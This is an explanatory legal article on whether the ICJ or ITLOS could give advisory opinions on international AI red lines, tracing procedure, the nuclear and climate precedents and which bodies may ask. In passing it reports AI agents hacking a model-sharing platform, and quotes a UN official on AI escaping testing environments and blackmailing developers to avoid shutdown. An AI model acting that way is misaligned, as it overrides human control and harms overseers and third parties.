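# Advisory opinions and AI red lines: interpreting international obligations before a dispute

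## What an advisory opinion is and what an AI red line is

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body entitled to ask one. It does not require an accusation against anyone, and it is not binding in the way a judgment is. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, has given advisory opinions since 1948, on subjects including Kosovo's declaration of independence and the legality of nuclear weapons. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg, which interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), also gives them.

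An AI red line is a proposed international prohibition on a specific AI behaviour or use, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Scientists, former heads of state and senior UN officials have asked governments to agree on a set of these prohibitions, so far without success.

A new treaty on AI red lines would bind only the states that join it, and a state that leads in AI may see little reason to join soon. A court can give an advisory opinion without a new treaty, because the opinion states what existing law already requires. The ICJ did this for nuclear weapons in 1996 and for climate change in 2025, and ITLOS did it for climate change in 2024. Whether a court could do the same for AI before any state has sued another depends partly on the procedure and partly on how much law there is to interpret.

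### Two procedures in one court

A contentious case is a lawsuit between states. One state files against another, or the two submit their dispute together, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) may hear it only if every state involved has accepted its jurisdiction. The Court's flyer *The Court at a glance* lists three ways to do so: states can make a special agreement about one dispute, join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court, or make a standing declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in advance. The Court may not take up a dispute on its own initiative. Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, a judgment binds only the parties and only in that particular case.

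This route is hard to use for AI. A government would have to allege that another government had broken a duty, and find a court whose jurisdiction both had accepted. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are based, has a standing declaration in force at the ICJ. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI under the precautionary principle, which requires action against severe risks even when there is no conclusive evidence of their probability. But it concedes that it might be hard to find an international tribunal with jurisdiction to test that principle against the AI threat, and suggests turning to human rights bodies instead.

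Advisory proceedings begin when the General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised UN body sends the ICJ a written request. A state cannot send one alone. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out that Vanuatu, the Pacific island state behind the climate request, could not have gone to the Court by itself. Once the request has arrived, however, the Court does not need any state's consent to its jurisdiction. A government that dislikes the question can vote against the request and argue against it before the Court, but it cannot end the proceedings by refusing to take part.

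Advisory proceedings have no parties. The Court invites states and international organisations that it thinks likely to have useful information, and others may ask to be invited. They are admitted if they are "likely to be able to furnish information on the question", according to the International Court of Justice's *Advisory opinion procedure followed by the ICJ* (2023). In the nuclear weapons proceedings, 28 states filed written statements and 22 spoke at the hearings. The Court's opinion does not bind even the body that asked for it. However, the law it interprets still binds states, according to a Swiss government fact sheet.

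The contrast is less clear in practice. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the ICJ about Israel's obligations towards UN agencies, other organisations and third states in the Occupied Palestinian Territory (International Court of Justice press release, *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion*, 2024). That request looks a lot like a dispute because it centres on a single state, and the lack of a defendant is largely a matter of form. The questions on nuclear weapons and climate change concerned every state. An AI request would most likely resemble those, if only because its sponsors would want votes from governments that do not want to be named.

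### The law a court may use

Judges at the ICJ must apply the law, not just say what they think would be wise. The 2023 edition of *The Court at a glance* lists the sources they use. Treaties are written agreements that bind the states that join them. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. General principles are ideas common to the world's legal systems, such as good faith, and can fill gaps left by treaties and custom. Earlier court decisions and the writings of leading scholars help judges find the law but are not law themselves.

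The climate request drew on nearly all of this. In it, the General Assembly asked the Court to have particular regard to six treaties, from the UN Charter to the Paris Agreement, and to unwritten duties such as due diligence, the standard of care by which a court judges a state's efforts to prevent harm. The sponsors of an AI request would have less law to cite. The only binding treaty on AI in general, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024 and has far fewer parties than the Paris Agreement.

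Custom is the harder source to use because it requires both consistent practice and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law obliges them to act as they do. By 1996 no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years, and opponents of nuclear weapons wanted the Court to treat that restraint as a rule. The Court found no customary ban because states were profoundly divided on whether the restraint expressed *opinio juris*, since many of them still relied on nuclear deterrence. Governments could likewise refrain from some use of AI for decades without creating a rule against it.

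### Three opinions on large dangers

The precedents that matter most for AI are two opinions from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and one from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). In a resolution of December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ to answer "urgently", according to the court's case overview, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. A much smaller body, the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law (COSIS), asked ITLOS to identify states' specific obligations under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (Dimitrakos, 2025, *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*).

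The ICJ's climate opinion began with students who lobbied their own governments for a legal answer. A coalition of small island countries led by Vanuatu then took the idea to the General Assembly. No state objected when the Assembly adopted the request, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). A later draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), dates the request to 29 March 2023. The Court's answer was unanimous. Verfassungsblog's *Once the Lawyers Move In, You Know the Problem Is Serious* (2026) summarizes the central holding in much the same way as the last row of the table.

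| Court | Who asked | Question | Request | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ | UN General Assembly | Is the threat or use of nuclear weapons ever lawful? | 15 December 1994 | 8 July 1996 | No specific ban exists; use is scarcely reconcilable with the law of armed conflict; no definite answer where a state's survival is at stake |
| ITLOS | COSIS | What must parties to UNCLOS do about climate change and the sea? | December 2022 | 21 May 2024 | Parties must prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gas emissions |
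| ICJ | UN General Assembly | What must states do to protect the climate system, and what follows if they cause significant harm? | 29 March 2023 | 23 July 2025 | States have stringent duties to protect the climate system, and a breach is an internationally wrongful act |

None of these results is an absolute prohibition of the kind a red line would set. In 1996 the ICJ came close to finding the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in all cases, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether a state might lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence. The two climate opinions set out how much effort states owe rather than what they may never do. The ICJ also gave its climate opinion without ruling on any particular state's conduct. That generality is the theme of Papadaki's *In a general manner*, which reviews the opinion a year on.

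### Before a dispute, after the harm

These opinions were anticipatory in the limited sense that no international court had yet found that a particular state broke the law by using a nuclear weapon or emitting greenhouse gases. The judges had to say what the rules were without a proven violation in front of them. But nuclear weapons had killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, half a century before the General Assembly sent its question, and in 2023 climate change was already harming the communities of the students behind the climate request.

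AI is in much the same position. AI systems have already acted harmfully, but no international court has ruled on any state's responsibility for such conduct. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026.

A court asked for an opinion before a dispute has no specific events to judge. In a lawsuit, judges can decide that what happened crossed a line without settling every other case. With an abstract question, they may try to consider all possible circumstances at once. When the ICJ left the self-defence question open in 1996, it cited the current state of the law and "the elements of fact at its disposal". A court asked about AI systems that do not yet exist would have even fewer facts.

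### What counts as an AI red line

The fullest public statement of the idea is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It is managed by two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The campaign defines red lines as specific prohibitions, agreed between states, on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

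A red line on *use* restricts what people and organisations do with AI. The campaign's examples include bans on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI systems and on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. A red line on *behaviour* concerns what the system itself can do. Examples include bans on developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and on systems that cannot be shut down immediately once meaningful human control over them is lost. The campaign does not endorse any of these examples in particular and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

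The distinction matters because lawmakers have done much more to restrict how AI is used than what it can do. The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain practices since February 2025, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) observed that all of those bans concerned how people apply AI to other people and that none limited what a system may be capable of. International law also applies mainly to states, so a court could not order a model to refrain from copying itself. At most, it could say in an advisory opinion that a state must forbid or prevent such systems within its reach, and the dispute would then be about how hard the state has to try.

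The campaign asked governments to reach agreement by the end of 2026. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that no such agreement existed. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the demand on 7 September in *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), his speech at the opening of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session. He shared the concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". He argued that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

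In the same speech, Türk made a narrower demand, joining calls to urgently prohibit weapons that can kill without human involvement. He cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. He was calling for political agreement throughout, and did not propose asking a court.

The choice between negotiating a rule and asking a court depends on whether the rule already exists. The clearest disagreement about this concerns autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade and agree that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that this law implicitly requires human control and judgment over such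 weapons. The United States regards control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply, but denies that they are existing legal requirements. This disagreement is about what the law now is, and an advisory opinion can answer that kind of question. A ban on self-replicating systems is further from any rule that states have accepted, so a court asked about it might have little to interpret.

*Autonomous Weapons* starts from the 1996 opinion and argues that the ICJ will one day need to rule on the legality of these weapons. No request for an advisory opinion on them has followed. The United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* lists questions that the General Assembly has sent to the Court, from the wall in the Occupied Palestinian Territory to climate change, and none of them concerns AI. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no advisory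 request on AI to any other international court either.

### The path of a request

When the International Court of Justice (ICJ) receives a written request for an advisory opinion, its Registrar notifies all states entitled to appear, and the Court issues an order inviting written statements. The Court then holds public hearings, deliberates and drafts the opinion as it would a judgment, and delivers it at a public sitting. The ICJ delivered its nuclear opinion nearly 19 months after the Assembly's vote and its climate opinion almost 28 months after. The ITLOS opinion took about 17 months from the request. At that pace, an answer to an AI question adopted in December 2026 would arrive between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

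The legal work during those months is harder to see. ITLOS and the regional human rights courts have their own versions of this process, while UN human rights committees publish interpretations of their treaties without waiting for a request. In outline, the legal work proceeds as follows.

1. An authorised body agrees on the wording of a question and sends it.
2. The court checks that it has jurisdiction, decides whether to answer, and sometimes narrows or rewords what it has received.
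3. The judges identify the applicable rules, many of them older than the technology in question.
4. If a specialised treaty covers the same ground, they decide whether the general duties still apply alongside it.
5. They turn a broad standard of care into obligations that a government can follow.
6. They settle the technical facts they need, without a trial.
7. The court delivers its opinion, and the requesting body, governments and other courts decide what to do with it.

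## Who can ask the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can give an advisory opinion only when an authorised body asks for one. *The ICJ and "progressive causes"* (Musto and Tzanakopoulos, 2025) therefore calls it an inherently "reactive" institution. Governments, companies and campaigners that want an opinion have to persuade an authorised body to request it.

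Article 65 of the Court's Statute allows the ICJ to answer "any legal question" from a body that has authority under the UN Charter to ask one. Article 96 of the Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask about any legal question. It allows other UN organs and the specialised agencies to ask only if the Assembly has authorised them, and only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". A specialised agency is an organisation with its own founding treaty and members that works with the UN in one field, such as health, labour or telecommunications.

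A question is legal if judges can answer it by applying law, even if it is abstract or politically motivated. "Does existing law oblige governments to prevent self-replicating AI?" would qualify, but "Should governments ban self-replicating AI?" would not, because answering it means choosing a policy. The Court can still decline to answer a legal question, but only for compelling reasons.

Hofbauer (2023), in *Not Just a Participation Trophy*, treats the Assembly's access to the Court as practically unrestricted, provided the question falls within the UN's purview. Some states have argued that the Assembly must also have a sufficient interest in the answer. The Court has never adopted that limit but has not entirely ruled it out. The UN now discusses almost every subject of international concern, so neither condition would exclude much. The agencies have much more limited access, as the World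 Health Organization (WHO) found.

### Why the Court turned the WHO away

In May 1993 the WHO's governing assembly asked the Court whether, in view of the health and environmental effects, a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, "including the WHO Constitution". In July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, but on the same day it answered the UN General Assembly's question on nearly the same subject.

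In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the ICJ first found that the WHO was authorised to request advisory opinions. The UN General Assembly had granted this authorisation in an agreement between the UN and the WHO, and nobody disputed it. Several states objected that the question was essentially political. The Court replied that it would have to identify states' obligations and assess whether using nuclear weapons complied with them, which is ordinary judicial work.

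The request failed because its question fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities, which the judges determined from the organisation's constitution. They accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures. But it had asked whether using the weapons was lawful. A nuclear explosion injures people in the same way whether or not it is legal, so the answer would not have changed what the WHO had to do for the victims.

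The WHO had argued that no health service could cope with the use of even one nuclear weapon, so prevention was the only appropriate response, and prevention required clarity about the law. Anyone who wanted a technical agency to request an opinion on dangerous AI would probably make a similar argument. The Court answered that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its listed functions. It also pointed out that the WHO's own expert group had said, in a 1987 report on nuclear war, that outlining the political steps to remove the threat was not the group's job.

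The judges relied on the principle of speciality. Unlike states, which have general powers, an international organisation has only the powers its founders gave it and any others it needs for its tasks. The Court added that, within the UN system, the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament are matters for the UN itself and "lie outside" the competence of the specialised agencies. Otherwise an agency could ask about the legality of any weapon that might affect its work.

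Supporters of the request also argued that a proper majority had adopted it, but the Court held that a correct vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks. They noted too that the General Assembly had welcomed the WHO's request in a resolution of its own. The judges took this as political support, not as a decision about the WHO's competence. The request also referred to the WHO Constitution, but the WHO could not seek an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions.

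Hofbauer accepts that the Court's refusal to answer the WHO may have seemed warranted while the Assembly's request was also before it. But she thinks the refusal did nothing to encourage agencies to ask about broader questions of international law, because governments are reluctant to put diplomatic effort into a request that will probably fail. Musto and Tzanakopoulos describe a wider habit of letting "blocking technicalities" decide which divisive questions the Court answers on their merits. The technicality did little harm in 1996 because the Assembly still received an answer, but if only the WHO had asked, there would have been no opinion on nuclear weapons.

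### A question about the agency's own treaty

The International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and workers take part, had an easier time with the Court. Its Convention No. 87 of 1948 protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. Over several decades, the experts who supervise the ILO's treaties came to read a right to strike into the convention. Employers' representatives began challenging that reading in 1989. In 2012 the dispute prevented the committee that examines breaches of ILO treaties from discussing a single case.

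In November 2023 the ILO's executive, the Governing Body, asked the ICJ whether the convention protects the right to strike. The employers' group and several member states had objected, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. In an earlier draft, the workers' side had also proposed asking whether the experts were competent to interpret the convention this way, but that question was not in the text the Governing Body voted on.

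In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the ICJ found unanimously that it had jurisdiction. It reasoned that the ILO has developed labour standards since 1919 and classes this convention as fundamental, and that the ILO's constitution sends disputes about the meaning of its conventions to the ICJ. Unlike the WHO, which had asked about rules on warfare made by other bodies, the ILO asked about its own treaty, and the answer affected which complaints its supervisors could examine.

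On 21 May 2026 the Court held, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It did not define the right's content or limits, or the conditions for exercising it. The Governing Body had asked for an urgent answer but waited just over 30 months, longer than the General Assembly waited for either the nuclear or the climate opinion.

The choice of requesting body also affected who could contribute. Because employers and workers help to run the ILO, the Court invited contributions from six organisations with consultative status there, including the main international federations of employers and workers. In the nuclear proceedings, the Court kept submissions from non-governmental organisations out of the case file, although the judges could read them in their library. If the General Assembly made the request, an AI company or a safety campaign would probably need a sympathetic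 government to present its views.

### The World Court Project

Both nuclear requests came out of one campaign. *World Court Project*, an account from the anti-nuclear network WISE, dates the campaign's official launch to 1992 and names three founders: the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms, the International Peace Bureau, and a doctors' group called International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. None of them could approach the Court, so they needed governments' support. They found enough of it in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states that had stayed outside the Cold War alliances.

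The campaigners lobbied the WHO and the General Assembly at the same time. Hofbauer reports that they expected the WHO to be easier because its delegates seemed less susceptible to outside political considerations. After a series of secret ballots, the WHO's members approved the request by 73 votes to 40, with 10 abstentions. The organisation's legal adviser doubted that the question fell within its functions, and took three months to send it to the Court.

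The first attempt in the General Assembly failed in 1993, when the sponsors withdrew their draft. *Nuclear dinosaurs against World Court Project* (1994), an article in the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor, blamed last-minute pressure from the United States, Britain and France. According to Hofbauer, the stated reason was progress in negotiations, but members of the Non-Aligned Movement also disagreed with one another, and some faced coercion and intimidation.

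The sponsors tried again a year later. By then the nuclear powers had been insisting that the WHO was the wrong body to ask, which Hofbauer mentions as one explanation for the change. Anyone who accepted that argument had a reason to let the Assembly ask instead.

On 15 December 1994 the General Assembly adopted resolution 49/75 K by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994) shows France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voting against. China did not vote, and Vanuatu, which later led the climate campaign, abstained. The request passed although fewer than half of the UN's 185 members voted for it and they cast slightly less than two-thirds of the yes and no votes. A minority therefore cannot stop a request in the Assembly, even if it includes most of the nuclear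 powers.

### From a classroom in Vanuatu to resolution 77/276

The UN adopted the climate campaign's resolution without a vote. Students began the campaign in a law school classroom in Vanuatu as Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change, according to Climate Action Network South Asia's *Major climate diplomacy breakthrough as UN unanimously adopts resolution* (2023). Vanuatu's government then worked with a core group of 18 states on a first draft of the resolution.

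The prime minister of Vanuatu told the General Assembly that the core group, which included countries from several regions and at different levels of development, debated the question at length before showing it to the other states in November 2022, and that several rounds of consultation followed (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*). The Assembly adopted resolution 77/276 by consensus in March 2023, with 132 co-sponsors, according to JURIST's *UN seeks International Court of Justice opinion on climate obligations* (2023).

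The Assembly adopted the request by consensus, meaning that no state insisted on a vote, but some states had reservations. The United States told the Assembly that diplomacy was the better way to tackle climate change and that a judicial process might not help, especially with such a broad question. Iran complained that the sponsors had ignored its proposal to ask about circumstances that excuse a state from acting. The European Union supported the request but stressed that it did not prejudge whether any state had broken the law.

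The sponsors of the nuclear weapons request could not hope for consensus, because several powerful governments based their defence on those weapons and could be expected to object. The ICJ's jurisdiction was equally secure in both cases, but most governments had publicly supported the climate question before the judges began work.

### More requests and unstable coalitions

Hofbauer counts 28 requests to the ICJ for advisory opinions up to early 2023, roughly one every three years. The requests on climate change, the right to strike and Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations then arrived within 21 months of one another.

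*The ICJ's New Role*, a student's report in the UC Davis Journal of International Law and Policy on a 2025 conference panel, offers two explanations for the recent requests: deadlock in the Security Council, which cannot act when its permanent members have interests at stake, and frustration with treaty-making, which depends on consent. These are the impressions of a few speakers, but the requests are consistent with them. The ILO, for example, went to the Court only after years of failed negotiation. Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade, so AI may well produce the same frustration.

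Most proposed requests still fail. Hofbauer describes drafts that never reach a vote because their sponsors cannot find enough support, and small states that fear losing development aid if they offend a powerful one. The requests that succeeded had particular advantages. Serbia asked a very narrow question about Kosovo's declaration of independence, and the request about the Chagos Archipelago, which Mauritius claims from Britain, benefited from Britain's declining influence at the UN.

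Coalitions can also weaken after a request has passed. In May 2026 the Assembly voted on a resolution welcoming the climate opinion and calling on states to comply with it. The United Nations University's case study *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024, updated 2026) lists eight states that voted against the resolution, including the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran. All four had let the original request pass three years earlier.

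Elections can also affect how states take part in advisory proceedings. Britain and the United States both filed written statements in the right-to-strike proceedings in May 2024. Both withdrew them after changes of government, Britain in October 2024 and the United States in September 2025, though Britain later spoke at the hearings.

A similar pattern appears in lawsuits between states. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Hague Group and the Uneven Volatility of Intervention Coalitions* (2026) follows a group of nine states that formed in January 2025 to coordinate legal and diplomatic measures in support of the Palestinians. Colombia, one of its chairs, left in October 2026 after a change of government. A month earlier, it had withdrawn its intervention in South Africa's case against Israel. The article argues that such coalitions are fragile because newly elected governments can join or leave with almost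 no legal consequences.

Advisory requests are better protected than interventions against a government changing its mind. Once the Assembly has sent its question, one government cannot withdraw it. The sponsors can still lose support at the hearings, and later the votes they need to act on the opinion.

### Who could ask about AI

Campaigners propose red lines in several fields, and no single agency covers them all. The main candidates to request an opinion have the following authority.

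| Body | Authority to ask | Field | Main obstacle for an AI request |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | UN Charter | Anything within the scope of the Charter | Winning a majority |
| Security Council | UN Charter | Legally unrestricted; mainly peace and security | Permanent members' opposition |
| Economic and Social Council | Assembly resolution of 1946 | Economic, social and human rights matters | Military uses lie outside its field |
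| UNESCO | Agreement with the UN, 1946 | Education, science and culture | It has no binding AI treaty to interpret |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Agreement with the UN, 1947 | Telecommunications | Most AI conduct lies outside its field |

UNESCO has the best claim among the agencies to request an opinion on AI red lines. In 2021 its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO could therefore show that it already sets standards for AI, whereas the Court found no WHO practice on the legality of nuclear weapons. But because the Recommendation is not binding, the Court would have to look for binding rules elsewhere, mostly in human rights treaties that UNESCO does not supervise, and opponents would argue that the question belonged to another part of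 the UN. UNESCO has used the advisory procedure once, in 1955, over staff contracts.

The ITU allocates radio frequencies and develops technical standards for communications networks, including some for AI. It could plausibly ask what its treaties require when AI systems operate those networks. A question about AI systems that copy themselves without permission would be much harder to defend. Such systems might well spread through telecommunications networks, but the WHO could also show that nuclear weapons affected health, and the Court still refused to answer its question.

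After the 1996 ruling, no specialised agency could ask the Court about military red lines, because they concern armaments and the use of force. This rules out asking whether a state may let an AI system launch nuclear weapons or kill people without human control.

Among the UN's own organs, the Economic and Social Council can ask about matters within its field because the Assembly has authorised it to. It has 54 members, none with a veto, and has asked twice, both times about the legal immunity of UN human rights experts. It might be able to ask about AI surveillance or social scoring. The Human Rights Council, where Volker Türk called for red lines in September 2026, has no such authorisation. It could recommend that the Assembly send a question, but when its predecessor recommended one about apartheid in 1981, no request followed.

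The Security Council could request an opinion on any AI red line if nine of its 15 members agreed, but any of the five permanent members might be able to veto the request. Lawyers disagree about whether such a request is a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. The Council has made only one request, in 1970, about South Africa's presence in Namibia. No permanent member voted against it, so it did not settle whether the veto applies. The United States and China, both permanent members, would have the most to lose from an unwelcome answer about AI.

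The General Assembly is therefore the most realistic route, and for military uses practically the only one. It has no veto, and abstentions do not count against a request. Serbia's 2008 question on Kosovo passed with 77 votes in favour, six against and 74 abstentions. The Assembly already widely supports work on autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on further talks by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Many of those governments may prefer talks to litigation, and some depend on American or Chinese technology, much as others depend on development aid. But the sponsors of an AI request would not need all 166 votes, since the 1994 request on nuclear weapons passed with 78.

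## How two small states opened the law of the sea tribunal

On 26 August 2022 the leaders of Antigua and Barbuda, Tuvalu and Palau met online and agreed to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires of its roughly 170 parties on climate change. The agreement of three states was enough, whereas the sponsors of the 1994 nuclear weapons request had won 78 votes in the UN General Assembly. The three states could do this because of a procedural rule that the Tribunal's judges had written themselves and a generous reading of one word in its Statute.

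### A power the convention does not mention

UNCLOS expressly provides for advisory opinions only from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of 11 of the Tribunal's 21 judges. The chamber answers questions from the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed beyond national limits. In 2011 the chamber gave an opinion on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. In July 2026 the Authority considered requesting another, on seabed activities by states outside the convention, according to the Centre for Community & Oceanic Law's *Statement* (2026).

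The convention does not expressly give the full Tribunal the power to issue advisory opinions. The judges included that power in Article 138 of the rules of procedure they adopted in 1997. Under that article, they may answer a legal question if another treaty "related to the purposes of the Convention" expressly allows a body to ask it. Ruys and Soete (2015), in *'Creeping' Advisory Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, point out that every other court with advisory powers has them explicitly in its founding treaty.

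Nobody used Article 138 until March 2013, when the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, an organisation of seven West African states, sent ITLOS four questions about fishing. They mostly concerned the responsibilities of a flag state, the state where a ship is registered, when its vessels fish illegally in another state's waters. The commission's members had signed a fisheries agreement the year before that allowed their ministers to consult the tribunal.

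Several governments objected that a court cannot give itself a power by writing a procedural rule. In ITLOS's *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission (SRFC)* (2015), the judges agreed that Article 138 was not the source of their jurisdiction. They found it in Article 21 of the Tribunal's Statute, an annex to UNCLOS with the same legal force. Article 21 covers disputes, applications, and "all matters specifically provided for" in another agreement that gives the Tribunal jurisdiction.

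The judges reasoned that "disputes" and "applications" both refer to contentious cases. They thought "matters" had to mean something more, or the drafters would have repeated "disputes", and concluded that it must include advisory opinions when another agreement provides for them. On this reading, Article 21 and the other agreement together create the jurisdiction, and Article 138 only sets conditions for using it. The judges voted unanimously that the Tribunal had jurisdiction, but they did not vote on the reasoning.

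The last step is the weakest, because "matters" could cover more than "disputes" without covering advisory opinions. *Agreement for the Establishment of the Commission of Small Island States*, by Freestone, Barnes and Akhavan, lists Argentina, Australia, China, Ireland, Spain, Thailand, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents of jurisdiction. Some opponents argued that UNCLOS's main article on jurisdiction mentions only disputes. Others noted that the ICJ's Statute also uses "matters" in its article on contentious cases. The Tribunal replied that the same word can have different meanings in different treaties.

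China (2023) set out the objections at length in its written statement on the climate request. The French text of Article 21, which is equally authoritative, has no noun corresponding to "matters". It uses a phrase meaning roughly "whenever this is", which China reads as referring back to disputes and applications. China also cited the negotiating history. Nine states proposed an advisory role for the full Tribunal in 1974, and West Germany made a similar proposal in 1976, but neither proposal entered the negotiating text. The United States was one of the nine, but by 2013 it opposed the full Tribunal having this power.

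Judge Cot was also unconvinced by the reasoning, which he called "convoluted" in *Declaration of Judge Cot* (Cot, 2015). He preferred a simpler argument, that nothing in UNCLOS prohibits advisory opinions and that no party had reacted to Article 138 in nearly two decades. His argument is more candid, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of speciality that the ICJ had applied to the WHO, because the absence of a prohibition does not confer a power.

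### A commission designed to ask

On 31 October 2021, the eve of the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, the prime ministers of Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed an agreement creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law (COSIS). The agreement took effect the same day. Article 2(2) of the agreement authorises the commission to ask ITLOS for advisory opinions "on any legal question within the scope of" UNCLOS, and cites Article 21 of the tribunal's Statute and Article 138 of its Rules.

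Freestone, Barnes and Akhavan write that the clause took advantage of the procedure the Tribunal had upheld in 2015. Akhavan was well placed to know, since he chaired the commission's legal experts and later represented the commission before the Tribunal.

Any member of the Alliance of Small Island States may join COSIS. The commission lists Palau as joining in November 2021, Niue in September 2022, and Vanuatu and Saint Lucia in December 2022. It therefore had six members when it filed the request on 12 December 2022, twice as many as when it approved the wording. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and the Bahamas joined later.

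The first part of the request concerned the specific obligations of UNCLOS parties to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution in relation to the effects of climate change. The second concerned their obligations to protect the marine environment from those effects.

Vanuatu was already seeking an opinion from the ICJ, and the commission endorsed that effort at the same meeting where it approved its own request to ITLOS. Lando gives one reason to pursue both in *Three Goals of States as They Seek Advisory Opinions from ITLOS*: a sponsor in the General Assembly has to bargain over the wording of its question, whereas a commission with a handful of members keeps control of it. The ITLOS route was also quicker. The tribunal received its question more than three months before the Assembly voted on Vanuatu's, and gave its opinion 14 months before the ICJ did.

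### The conditions for a request

In *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Commission of Small Island States* (2024), ITLOS reaffirmed its reading of Article 21 and then checked whether the request met the conditions.

1. *There is an international agreement related to the purposes of UNCLOS.* The COSIS Agreement qualified because its preamble concerns the harm that emissions do to the sea, and protecting the marine environment is one of UNCLOS's main objectives. The Tribunal did not require a minimum number of parties.
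2. *The agreement specifically provides for requests to ITLOS.* Article 2(2) does.
3. *A body authorised under the agreement sends the request.* The commission had approved it, and its co-chairs sent it.
4. *The question is legal.* The judges could answer by interpreting UNCLOS and identifying other relevant rules.
5. *The question has a "sufficient connection" with the purpose of the agreement.* This condition comes from Article 21, and the judges found the questions directly relevant to the commission's work.

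In 2015 the Tribunal had borrowed the phrase "sufficient connection" from the opinion in which the ICJ refused to answer the WHO's question because it failed that test. COSIS could easily meet the test. Its founders had given the commission the purpose of contributing to the definition and development of international law on climate change, so almost any question about that law would be relevant.

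SCC Online reports that the judges unanimously found that they had jurisdiction and decided to answer. Some participants wanted the Tribunal to determine states' duties under the Paris Agreement, but it addressed only obligations under UNCLOS, partly because Article 2(2) of the founders' agreement covers only questions within that convention's scope. It used other treaties to help interpret those obligations.

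The West African fisheries agreement was even more restrictive. It applied only to waters under its members' jurisdiction, so in 2015 the Tribunal limited its opinion to their exclusive economic zones, where each state controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

### An answer for everyone at the request of a few

Cot had objected to this route before COSIS existed, and he cast the only vote against answering the fisheries request. He pointed out that a request to the ICJ normally follows a debate in which every state concerned can help draft the question. Coastal states had written the fisheries questions without the flag states. He warned that as few as two states could use an agreement between themselves to gain an advantage over others.

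Lando shows how this might happen. Mauritius obtained its ICJ opinion on the Chagos Archipelago through the General Assembly, but it could have arranged for ITLOS to say what makes a country a "coastal State" under UNCLOS. The answer to this generally worded question could have helped Mauritius in a dispute that Britain had not agreed to take to court.

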